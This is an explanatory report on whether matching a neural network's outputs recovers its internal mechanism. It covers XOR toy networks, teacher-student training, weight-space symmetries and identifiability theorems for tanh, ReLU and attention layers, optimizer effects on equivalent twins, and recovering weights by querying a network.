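# Does matching a neural network's behavior recover its internal mechanism?

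## What does it mean for two networks to behave alike and to work alike?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or a coded piece of text, combines them in layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs other numbers. Engineers train the network by adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to a set of targets. The targets often come from people or measurements, but they can also come from another network. In that case, training produces an imitation, a second network whose outputs agree with those of the first.

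Anyone who can run two networks can compare their outputs, but matching outputs don't show that the networks compute them in the same way, because many different calculations have the same result. In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter can conclude about the inside of a machine from its inputs and outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment, some different machine would have given the same results.

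### Four small networks

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. In a feed-forward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results only to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

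A network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units has the form

f(a, b) = v₁ ReLU(p₁a + q₁b + t₁) + v₂ ReLU(p₂a + q₂b + t₂) + c.

The p's and q's are incoming weights, the t's are biases, the v's are output weights and c is an output bias. From here on, "the weights" means all nine numbers, including the biases. Each setting of the weights computes an input-output map, called its realized function.

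The examples below all compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two Boolean inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is a common textbook example because a single unit with a yes-or-no output cannot compute it, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969.

- Network A: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Network A′: ½ ReLU(2a + 2b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)
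- Network C: 2 ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a + 1) − 1

A is the standard solution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the same weights but adds a ReLU at the output, which does not change the result for inputs between 0 and 1. A′ is A with the first hidden unit doubled and its output weight halved.

| Input (a, b) | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
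| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Networks A, B and C give the same outputs on the four Boolean inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the outputs of A and B differ by as much as XOR's two possible outputs do, and at (2, 0), the outputs of B and C also differ.

### Teacher and student

Researchers study imitation using the teacher-student setup. The teacher is a network with fixed weights. An experimenter feeds it inputs, records its outputs, and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce them, typically by reducing the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), both networks have one hidden layer and the form of f above, but they may have different numbers of hidden units. *A Teacher-Student Perspective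 on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) gives both networks the same architecture, which guarantees that a perfect solution exists, since the student can have the same weights as the teacher.

The attraction of the setup is that the experimenter holds the answer key. When the targets come from photographs or human writing, there is no "true" network to compare the trained one with. Here there is, and the experimenter can open both and look. (When the teacher is a large working model and the student learns from its output probabilities or from text it has written, the usual name is distillation.)

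More than one set of weights can match a teacher perfectly. If A is the teacher, a student with the weights of A′ also makes no errors. Training on outputs cannot favor one over the other. *CrossGMN* (2026) proves that functionally equivalent teachers, meaning teachers that give the same outputs on all inputs, lead a student along identical training paths from the same starting weights. This is because the training loss depends on the teacher only through its outputs, so replacing A with A′ leaves the loss unchanged.

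### How widely the outputs agree

In this report, two networks match behaviorally if their outputs agree on a stated set of inputs, which may be a finite sample, a distribution or all possible inputs. The claim that a student matches its teacher is therefore incomplete unless the inputs are specified.

A finite sample is what any actual test uses, and it can mislead badly. The four Boolean inputs are such a sample. Adding more points does not help much if they lie in the wrong places: A and B agree along all four edges of the unit square, which is infinitely many inputs, and at no point inside it. (The gap at an interior point is twice the distance to the nearest edge, so it peaks at the center.)

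In larger networks, too, a student can match a teacher's outputs on the training data without recovering its hidden units. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) used a teacher with 512 hidden units and about 407,000 weights that had learned to classify handwritten digits. They trained students, each with four times as many hidden units, on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digit images. The students fitted those outputs with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but the error was about 5 on pictures of clothing, which neither network had seen in training. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the teacher's hidden units from the students', the average cosine distance between the reconstructed and original weight vectors was 0.72, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way and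 1 that they are perpendicular.

Agreement over a distribution is measured on inputs drawn at random from a stated source, so the same two networks can agree closely under one source and poorly under another. If the source is the unit square, sampled uniformly, B and C match perfectly and A differs from both by one third on average. If the source yields Boolean inputs 999 times in 1,000 and (0.5, 0.5) once, A and B agree 99.9% of the time.

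Whether two networks behave alike also depends on what counts as agreement. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) compares a student with its teacher by the divergence between their probabilities, the ratio of their perplexities (how poorly each predicts text), and how often both rank the same token first. A student could do well on the last measure and still assign quite different probabilities. Averages can hide even more disagreement. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define a version of sameness over a distribution that requires only an expected value to stay fixed, so errors on individual inputs can cancel.

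Two networks are functionally equivalent if they agree on all inputs. A and A′ are functionally equivalent because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z) for every z, so halving the output weight cancels the doubling. B and C are not. They agree wherever a − b is at most 1, which includes the whole unit square, but beyond that region C's second hidden unit stays at zero and C's output grows twice as fast as B's. Functional equivalence implies agreement on every sample and every distribution, but agreement on a particular sample or distribution does not imply functional equivalence. Testing alone cannot establish it because no one can test infinitely many inputs. Establishing it requires a proof, or an assumption about the architecture strong enough to replace one.

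### Weights, representations and algorithms

A network's mechanism is the chain of causal steps inside it that leads from input to output. People describe that chain at different levels, so saying that two networks "work the same way" is just as incomplete.

The most detailed level is the weights. By this standard A and A′ have different mechanisms, which seems too strict, because we learn nothing about XOR from the doubled scale of one hidden unit. A change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged is called a symmetry. Examples include rescaling a ReLU unit and reordering the hidden units, and which others exist depends on the architecture. Comparisons of weights normally ignore such changes.

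A coarser level is the representation, the pattern of activity that an input produces in a hidden layer. The table below shows the activity of the two hidden units for each Boolean input. The last column comes from an experiment described later.

| Network | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Output after replacing unit 1 / unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 / −1 |
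| A′ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | 2 / −1 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 / 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 / 2 |

A produces the same hidden activity for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Jurafsky and Martin say this merger makes XOR easy for the output layer. B merges (0, 0) and (1, 1) instead, and keeps (0, 1) and (1, 0) apart. When exactly one input is on, an observer can therefore tell which one from B's hidden layer but not from A's, even though the two networks produce the same outputs.

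A′ has A's representation, stretched along one axis. Whether that counts as "the same" is a choice, and it matters for large networks because two networks trained separately have no shared coordinates in which to compare their activity. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* avoids this problem by using a student that is a copy of the teacher, a language model with half a billion weights, with some layers reset to new starting values. The two therefore begin in largely the same coordinates.

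The coarsest level is the algorithm, meaning the steps described in terms a person would use. On Boolean inputs, A counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. B computes how far a exceeds b and how far b exceeds a, and adds the two. C computes b − a and reverses the sign when a is larger. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split an explanation at this level into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Both can be ambiguous. If activities of 1 and 2 both stand for "true", A's first unit computes OR, its second computes AND, and the network computes "OR but not AND", which is a second reading of the same weights. Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations of this kind throughout their own tiny XOR networks.

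*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two algorithmic interpretations as equivalent if their implementations in neural networks are equivalent. Testing for equivalence then means comparing the networks' representations, which can at least be measured.

The more direct way to compare mechanisms is by intervention, which means setting an internal activation by hand to see how the output changes. For example, we can run each network on (1, 0) but replace one hidden unit's activation with the value it has on (1, 1). The last column of the table gives the outputs. A and A′ respond identically. B responds differently from all the others, no matter how its hidden units are paired with theirs, so B and C differ under this intervention even though they agree on every input in the unit square.

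But A and C yield the same two numbers in opposite order, so an experimenter who did not know how to pair up their units would see no difference. A second experiment, which runs both networks on (0, 0) with replacement values from (1, 0), distinguishes them: A gives 1 or 0, depending on which unit is replaced, and C gives 2 or −1. Intervention experiments, like behavioral tests, cover only finitely many cases, so a claim of "same mechanism" needs to state which interventions it covers.

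### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always generate different probability distributions over the data, so that unlimited data would be enough to determine the true values. If an outcome depends on two parameters only through their product, no amount of data can distinguish 2 and 3 from 1 and 6, but the product, 6, is still identifiable.

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the parameters and the function they compute corresponds to the distribution. All the weight settings that compute the same function form an equivalence class. Zhao and colleagues call the weights identifiable up to a given group of symmetries if those symmetries can turn any member of a class into any other. A and A′ belong to the same class and differ in the same way as the settings in the product example, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights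 and bias by a positive number doesn't change the function if the output weight is divided by that number. Méloux and colleagues apply the concept to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards of validity.

Whether B's behavior determines its weights depends on which inputs are considered. Over the whole plane, B computes |a − b|, which bends only along the line a = b. A two-unit network can produce that bend only if both units switch on at that line, in opposite directions, so the function determines B's weights up to reordering and rescaling. If the inputs are restricted to the unit square, C also behaves like B. No reordering or rescaling turns B into C, because rescaling leaves a bias of zero at zero and C has a hidden unit with bias 1. B's values on the square therefore don't determine its weights, even up to reordering and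 rescaling.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. Beiser and colleagues trained student networks that failed to recover a teacher's weights from 60,000 queries, but they did recover the same teacher's weights with 180,000 better-chosen queries. The first attempt failed because its queries gave too little information, not because no set of queries could give enough.

### Inspecting a copy

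Suppose a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret. An inspector has black-box access to the model, meaning that only its inputs and outputs are visible. The inspector also has white-box access to a student, a second model trained on those outputs, and can see its weights and activations. The inspector might study the student and report the findings as if they described the original.

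If A is the original and B is the copy, the two networks match on all four Boolean inputs. The inspector examines the copy, finds two differences that are zero whenever the inputs are equal, and predicts that the original will output 0 at (0.5, 0.5), but the original outputs 1. If B is the original and C is the copy, predictions of outputs are correct across the unit square but wrong at (2, 0), and predictions about interventions fail even within the square. An account of the algorithm carries over intact only between A and A′.

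Real audits face this problem because they are often about mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit for hidden mechanisms behind benign behavior. The researchers also trained 30 recurrent networks (networks with loops, which read a sequence step by step) on running parity, which is XOR extended to longer sequences, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the parity, by transplanting activity from one sequence to another and requiring the output to follow more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. An inspector who assumed that one network's count held for another would often be wrong.

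He and colleagues also built a recurrent network and a chain without loops whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. Input-output trials at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, provided the unit is in the system being tested and not in a copy of it.

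## Which weight settings compute exactly the same function?

Networks A and A′ compute the same function and differ only in the scale of one hidden unit. If all functionally equivalent networks were this closely related, anyone who knew that a copy matched its original on every input could trust what they learned about the original from the copy's weights. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have studied when equivalent networks are this similar. Networks built from tanh units, an older design, nearly always have only closely related equivalents. The same is often true of ReLU networks with several hidden layers, but some of their weight settings have equivalents that work differently inside.

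### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

A network with one hidden layer of h units and one output computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + t₁) + … + v_hσ(w_h·x + t_h) + c.

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the nonlinear function, and hidden unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, bias tᵢ and output weight vᵢ. The order of the terms in the output sum doesn't matter, so swapping two hidden units, along with their weights and biases, changes the list of weights but not the function. The h hidden units can be ordered in h! ways (h × (h − 1) × … × 1).

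Other symmetries depend on σ. The function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If we flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, its activity changes sign, and flipping the sign of its output weight cancels the change. We can do this to each unit independently, which gives 2^h combinations of signs. Combined with the h! orderings, that makes h! × 2^h equivalent settings, or 48 for three units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

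Sign flips don't work for ReLU, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive. ReLU units can be rescaled, as in the change from A to A′. Each unit can be rescaled independently by any positive number, so infinitely many weight settings compute the same function, even when no unit is redundant. Rescaling preserves the boundary where a unit switches on and which side of it is the "on" side. It also preserves the output weight times the length of the incoming weight vector, which measures how much the output's slope changes at the boundary.

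Zhao and colleagues give one rule that covers these cases. Suppose that applying a matrix g before the nonlinearity σ has the same effect as applying some matrix ρ(g) after it. Then multiplying the incoming weights by g and the outgoing weights by the inverse of ρ(g) leaves the network's function unchanged. Matrices that reorder the units meet this condition for any σ that acts on each unit separately, sign changes meet it for tanh, and positive scalings meet it for ReLU. If there is no nonlinearity between two layers, any invertible matrix meets it. In a deep network, the rule applies at every hidden layer.

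### Redundant units

The count of 48 holds only if each of the three units does something the others cannot. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, call two units clones if they have the same incoming weights and bias. Only the sum of the clones' output weights affects the function, so output weights of 1 and 0 are equivalent to 3 and −2. If the output weights add up to zero, the clones cancel, and their shared incoming weights and bias can take any values. The same is true of the incoming weights and bias of a single disconnected unit, which has an output weight of zero. With two inputs, these are three arbitrary numbers, so a three-unit tanh network with one disconnected unit has infinitely many equivalents.

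Cancellation does not require clones. Vlačić and Bölcskei give an example with the clipped ReLU, written ρ here, which equals ReLU up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on:

ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) = 0 for every x.

Between 0 and ½, the first two terms cancel and the third is zero. Between ½ and 1, the terms are x, −½ and −(x − ½). Above 1, they are 1, −½ and −½. The three units are all different, but the terms always sum to zero. Attaching these units to the end of any network whose single output stays in the range of ρ therefore produces a network that always outputs zero, so infinitely many networks of different depths and widths compute the same function.

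To exclude such cases, theorists usually restrict attention to minimal networks, those whose function no smaller version of the same network can compute.

### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that minimal networks with one hidden tanh layer have no symmetries beyond the h! × 2^h already counted. A network with one hidden tanh layer is minimal unless some output weight is zero, some hidden unit's incoming weights are all zero, or two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign.

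The proof uses the linear independence of tanh units. If none of the units in a collection is constant and no two agree up to sign, then a weighted sum of them, plus a constant, is zero everywhere only if all the coefficients are zero. When two minimal networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of this form that is zero everywhere. Every unit in the first network must therefore cancel against a unit in the second that has the same weights, up to sign.

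Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994, under three conditions that Vlačić and Bölcskei restate:

- Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
- Every weight between adjacent layers is nonzero.
- If one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator (at most 100 times the square of the next layer's width).

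Any two networks that meet these conditions and compute the same function have the same depth and widths, and their weights agree up to reordering and sign flips. Fefferman extended the network's function to complex-valued inputs, where tanh goes to infinity at regularly spaced points. The pattern of these points in the whole network encodes its architecture and weights.

Fefferman's conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy them with probability 1. Real networks aren't drawn that way, since engineers often leave out biases or connect units only sparsely. Vlačić and Bölcskei object that someone working in machine learning would hardly call Fefferman's networks generic. Their own theorem covers networks of any depth and requires only that there be no clones, but they have to construct the nonlinearity specially. They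 can make it as close as they like to tanh, the clipped ReLU and many others.

That result also shows that exact identifiability can be of little practical use. If we replace ρ in the three clipped-ReLU units that cancel with one of the constructed functions that never differs from it by more than a tiny amount ε, the network's output is within a small multiple of ε of zero everywhere. In principle that output determines the weights, but at ordinary measurement precision it would be indistinguishable from zero. None of these theorems implies that networks with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal weights.

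### Reading a ReLU network from its creases

A ReLU network with two inputs computes a surface made of flat pieces that meet along creases, like folded paper. Each crease marks where some hidden unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the crease is a straight line. A unit in the second layer switches where a weighted sum of first-layer activities crosses zero. Its crease is straight as long as the same first-layer units are on, and it changes direction where it crosses a first-layer crease. (With more inputs, the creases are bent planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts.)

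The way creases cross therefore indicates which layers they belong to. If only one of two crossing creases bends, it belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, both normally belong to the same layer. The change of slope across a crease determines a product of weights. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to develop a procedure for reconstructing a network.

A uniqueness claim is stronger when it covers more rival networks. Rolnick and Kording's argument guarantees that a network is unique among those whose creases are all visible and cross in the required way, but a network without that pattern might still compute the same function. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) ruled out more rivals. They considered ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, and whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each. For these networks, they proved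 that every weight setting in some open set is unique among all generic settings. "Generic" means that the weights avoid certain exact coincidences. An open set contains all sufficiently small changes to each of its points, so it occupies some volume.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removed both restrictions. It proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weight settings. Any setting of the same architecture that computes the same function as one of these differs from it only by reordering and rescaling neurons.

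Grillo and Montúfar construct such a network layer by layer. The first layer's creases cross a chosen region of input space as nearly parallel lines that never meet there. They then choose second-layer weights so that every second-layer crease crosses every first-layer crease. They repeat this step for the third layer inside a smaller region, and so on. If all the units in a later layer were inactive, the output would be constant and earlier creases would vanish from it, so they ensure that each layer has at least one active unit throughout the original region. These properties survive small changes to the weights, so the construction gives an open set of weight settings.

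So far, the settings are unique only among generic settings. The non-generic settings form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they compute do too, and these can't include every function in the construction. Discarding the functions they do include leaves an open set on which uniqueness holds among all settings, generic or not.

The argument requires each layer to have at least two units. If a layer has only one, all later layers depend on a single number, so their creases cannot cross one another. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a single-unit layer have no identifiable settings.

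The theorem implies an exact value for an architecture's functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes of the weights can change the function. Each hidden unit can be rescaled in one way without changing the function, so the functional dimension cannot exceed the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. Grillo and Montúfar proved that it always reaches this bound if the input and hidden layers have at least two units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 6 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 13 weights and biases, so its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs has 407,050 weights and biases and a functional dimension of 406,538, so rescaling accounts for about a tenth of a percent of the total.

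### Minimal ReLU networks with extra freedom

Minimality is enough for identifiability in tanh networks with one hidden layer, but not in deep ReLU networks. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer whose weights and bias are all positive is always active. It therefore acts as a linear function and creates no crease.

Let p and q be the activities of two first-layer units, and suppose the network's two outputs are 2p + q and p + 2q. One network could compute each output in its own second-layer unit. Another could compute 3p + 3q in one unit and p + 2q in the other, then subtract the second from the first to get 2p + q. A single second-layer unit could not supply both outputs, so neither network has an unnecessary unit. But reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one network into the other. Grillo and Montúfar proved that minimal networks with this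 kind of freedom fill an open set in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a different kind of freedom in networks with two hidden layers. Consider

ReLU(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − 1).

In ReLU(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − 1), the outer unit is off unless a is greater than 1, so the output doesn't depend on the first inner unit switching on at exactly a = 0. That unit could switch on at a = −5 instead if the outer bias were adjusted to compensate: ReLU(ReLU(a + 5) − ReLU(b) − 6) is the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues say that the outer layer hides the inner unit's boundary. This happens if every unit in the second hidden layer has a positive weight from that inner unit, negative weights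 from all the other inner units, and a negative bias.

If the second hidden layer has only one unit, as it does here, there is a stranger equivalent:

ReLU(ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(−b) − 1).

The two formulas agree because a − ReLU(b) always equals (a − b) − ReLU(−b). At a = 4 and b = 2, for example, the left side is 4 − 2 and the right side is 2 − 0. Yet only the first network has a unit that depends on a alone. Small changes to the weights do not remove the ambiguity, because each nearby network can be rewritten in the same way.

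Even the layer where a step happens can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar describe a function of two inputs with three creases that meet at a point. For each crease, they give a network that produces that crease in the first hidden layer and the other two in the second. But this example depends on an exact coincidence in the weights.

### How much of weight space is identifiable?

Grillo and Montúfar's theorem shows that identifiable settings occupy some volume of weight space, which could be almost all of it or a tiny fraction. The same ReLU architecture can have both an open set of identifiable settings and an open set of minimal settings that are not identifiable. In networks with a polynomial nonlinearity, by contrast, if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are.

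Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete test for networks with two hidden layers, where the first layer has at least two units but no more units than there are inputs. The test depends only on the signs of the weights and biases. A generic setting is unidentifiable in exactly three cases: some second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on; some second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off; or the second layer hides a first-layer boundary as described above.

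If all combinations of signs are equally likely, we can calculate the identifiable share by counting. It is 53% with two units in each hidden layer and 99% with ten in each. With two in the first and ten in the second, it is under 6%, because each second-layer unit has a one in four chance of being always on or always off.

These figures are for weights drawn at random and may not hold after training, which might favor settings in which units have mixed signs or push units permanently off. Grillo and Montúfar list the size and distribution of the identifiable set in general architectures as an open problem. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a particular trained network is identifiable just because an open set of identifiable settings exists. In the architectures that the sign test covers, someone with white-box access can run it, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues also provide an efficient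 algorithm that decides whether two generic networks compute the same function. Deeper networks do not reduce to this case, because the same researchers proved that a network with three hidden layers can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own.

### Attention layers

Modern language models are transformers, which alternate ordinary feed-forward layers with attention layers. In an attention layer, the model represents each token as a vector, and several "heads" move information between tokens. Each head multiplies a token's vector x by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. The score that decides how much token m draws on token n is the inner product of m's query and n's key:

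score = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_nᵀ.

An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and the score stays the same, as long as we multiply W_K by the inverse transpose of M. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate of every query, the change to W_K halves the first coordinate of every key. M can also mix coordinates. A similar change works for the value matrix, which determines what a token sends, and the output matrix, which writes the result back. The heads can also come in any order, because the layer adds up their results.

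Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate an earlier theorem about attention layers in which all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. If two such layers compute the same function, they have equally many heads and differ only by the order of the heads and by two invertible maps within each head. This leaves far more freedom than ReLU rescaling does. In a head that maps vectors of length 768 to queries, keys and values of length 64 (the sizes in GPT-2 small), each map contains 64² = 4,096 free numbers. Together, the two maps have about 4% as many free numbers as the head has weights.

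Attention as described so far ignores word order, so transformers must encode position separately. The original transformer added a fixed position vector to each token, which shifts the inputs without changing the symmetries. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This places a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so the map M now cancels only if applying it before or after that rotation gives the same result. Tran and colleagues proved that the maps with this property are those that rotate and scale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, so for a head of size 64 the query-key freedom falls from 4,096 numbers to 64. The value-output freedom stays at 4,096.

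Grouped-query attention also reduces the freedom to change weights without changing the function. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change to the shared key matrix requires a matching change to every query matrix in the group, so the group has one independent query-key map instead of one per head. Likewise, a change to the shared value matrix requires a matching change to every output matrix in the group. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads therefore has 8 independent query-key maps and 8 independent value-output maps.

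The theorem on attention compares single layers on every possible sequence of vectors, but an attention layer inside a transformer receives only what earlier layers can produce. In ReLU networks, a similar restriction creates the always-on units, because later layers receive no negative values. Whole transformers may well have symmetries beyond those of their parts for the same reason.

### Which differences matter to an auditor?

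An auditor who studies a functionally equivalent copy of a network needs findings that also apply to the original. A useful test is whether every intervention on one network has a counterpart in the other with the same effect on the output.

By this criterion, reordering, sign flips, rescaling and the invertible maps in attention are harmless. If a unit in the copy is always twice as active as its partner in the original, then setting it to 2 in the copy corresponds to setting the partner to 1. These symmetries can still mislead an auditor who measures quantities that they change. Rescaling changes which units have the largest incoming weights, so ranking units by the size of those weights is meaningless. In a model without rotary encoding, a single coordinate of a key vector is also meaningless, because an invertible map can mix it with all the others. An auditor can safely report attention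 scores and the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which are the same in all equivalent versions.

Clones are more troublesome for an auditor who switches off units one at a time. Suppose one network has a single unit with output weight 1, and an equivalent network replaces it with two clones with output weights 3 and −2. The auditor finds one modest contributor in the first network, and a strong contributor and a strong suppressor in the second. Always-on units cause a similar problem. In the example with outputs 2p + q and p + 2q, switching off the unit that computes p + 2q changes one output in the first network and both in the second. In each of these cases, the auditor can get a reliable answer by treating the group of units as a whole.

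The rewritten ReLU network can respond differently from the original when we change an inner unit. At a = 4 and b = 2, both versions output 1. If we set the second inner unit to zero, the first version's output rises to 3, because that unit was subtracting b. In the second version, that unit is already at zero, so the output stays at 1. An auditor checking whether the model has an internal signal that depends on a alone would get opposite answers from the two networks, even though they give the same output for every input. Nobody has measured how often trained models contain structures of this kind.

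### What happens when equivalent networks keep training

Two student networks that compute the same function with different weights can behave differently after the same further training, because training acts directly on their weights. This matters to auditors, who often examine a model that its developer will train further. Replacing a teacher with another network that computes the same function, however, makes no difference to its student.

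Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this with pairs of small transformers, which Singh calls "gauge twins". Each pair began as two copies of one network, and in one copy Singh applied a random rotation to the queries and keys of each head. The twins computed the same function at the start, then trained on the same data in the same order. Each network had two layers with four heads per layer and was trained on addition modulo 47.

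Computers round numbers, so even equivalent twins would drift apart slightly. To measure this drift, Singh also trained "noise twins", which differ at the start only by a perturbation of one part in ten million, with no rotation. An optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) breaks the symmetry if the gauge twins separate more than the noise twins do.

With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by a small multiple of the gradient, the gauge twins stayed as close to each other as the noise twins did. With Adam, the usual choice for language models, the gauge twins' outputs after the first step differed about 10,000 times as much as the noise twins' outputs did. By the end of training, the gauge twins' query-key products, which no rotation can change, differed by 56%.

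The twins diverge because Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam's first step divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, so both weights move by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In a twin whose coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight. Rotated back to the original coordinates, that step is in the direction (3, 4). SGD would have moved both networks in the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates. When Singh replaced Adam's separate estimates with a single one shared by all coordinates, the twins no longer diverged.

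The twins could still have learned the same algorithm for modular addition despite the 56% figure, because different query-key products can implement the same algorithm. The split also doesn't make one twin worse. In a related test, Singh trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) on text. Adam separated those twins at the first update too, yet their losses on new text ended up within 0.0008 nats of each other. But the separation did raise the loss when Singh averaged the weights of two gauge twins trained from scratch on text. Even after rotating one to fit the other as well as possible, the average had a loss 0.052 nats higher than the twins' own. For twins trained with the optimizers that respect rotations, the increase was essentially zero.

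Under SGD, equivalent networks stay equivalent if they differ by rotations, reorderings or sign flips, but not if they differ by rescaling. Suppose we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its output weight, as in network A′. The gradient for the incoming weights is then half as large, so one step of SGD changes those weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. It changes the output weight by four times as much relative to its size. A and A′ would therefore come to compute different functions under SGD as well.

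*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) analyzes the limit of SGD with infinitely small steps. One example is a linear network whose two layers are 2 × 2 matrices. It has four independent continuous symmetries, three stretches and one rotation. Training conserves three quantities, such as the difference between the squared weights into and out of a hidden unit, and each corresponds to a stretch. Stretching a network changes these quantities, so a stretched copy starts with different values and keeps them throughout training. An audit of the copy that is correct about the original can therefore become wrong about it after both networks have the same further training.

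## Can the weights be recovered by querying the network?

Researchers have developed procedures that recover a network's weights using only queries, which means choosing inputs and recording the outputs. A proof that a network's function determines its weights doesn't provide such a procedure. Some procedures find where a ReLU network's output changes slope and calculate the weights from those points. Others train student networks on the original network's outputs and search the students for the original's hidden units. Both approaches work on small networks, under conditions that rarely hold when a developer trains one model to imitate another.

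### One hidden unit on a line

Suppose a teacher has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x − 4) + 1.

We know the network has this form but not the numbers in it. Querying it at 0, 1, 4 and 5 gives 1, 1, 13 and 19. The output is flat between the first two points and has a slope of 6 between the last two. If we extend these two straight pieces, they meet at the crease, x = 2.

The position of the crease gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight. The change in slope gives the output weight times the size of the incoming weight, here 3 × 2 = 6. Weights of 6 and 1 would give the same product, but they are only a rescaling of 3 and 2.

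We also need to know which side of the crease the unit is active on. Here it must be the right side, because the output is flat on the left. In a larger network, other units may be active on both sides, so neither side is flat. The units 3 ReLU(2x − 4) and 3 ReLU(4 − 2x) have the same crease and the same change in slope, and differ only by the straight line 6x − 12. A single crease therefore determines a unit's incoming weights only up to scale and sign, and finding the sign requires other information.

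### Tracing creases through the layers

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to networks with many inputs and several layers. They query points along long random lines through the input space. Wherever the slope changes between neighboring points, they add queries until they locate the crease. They then find nearby points on the same crease and fit a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space) through them.

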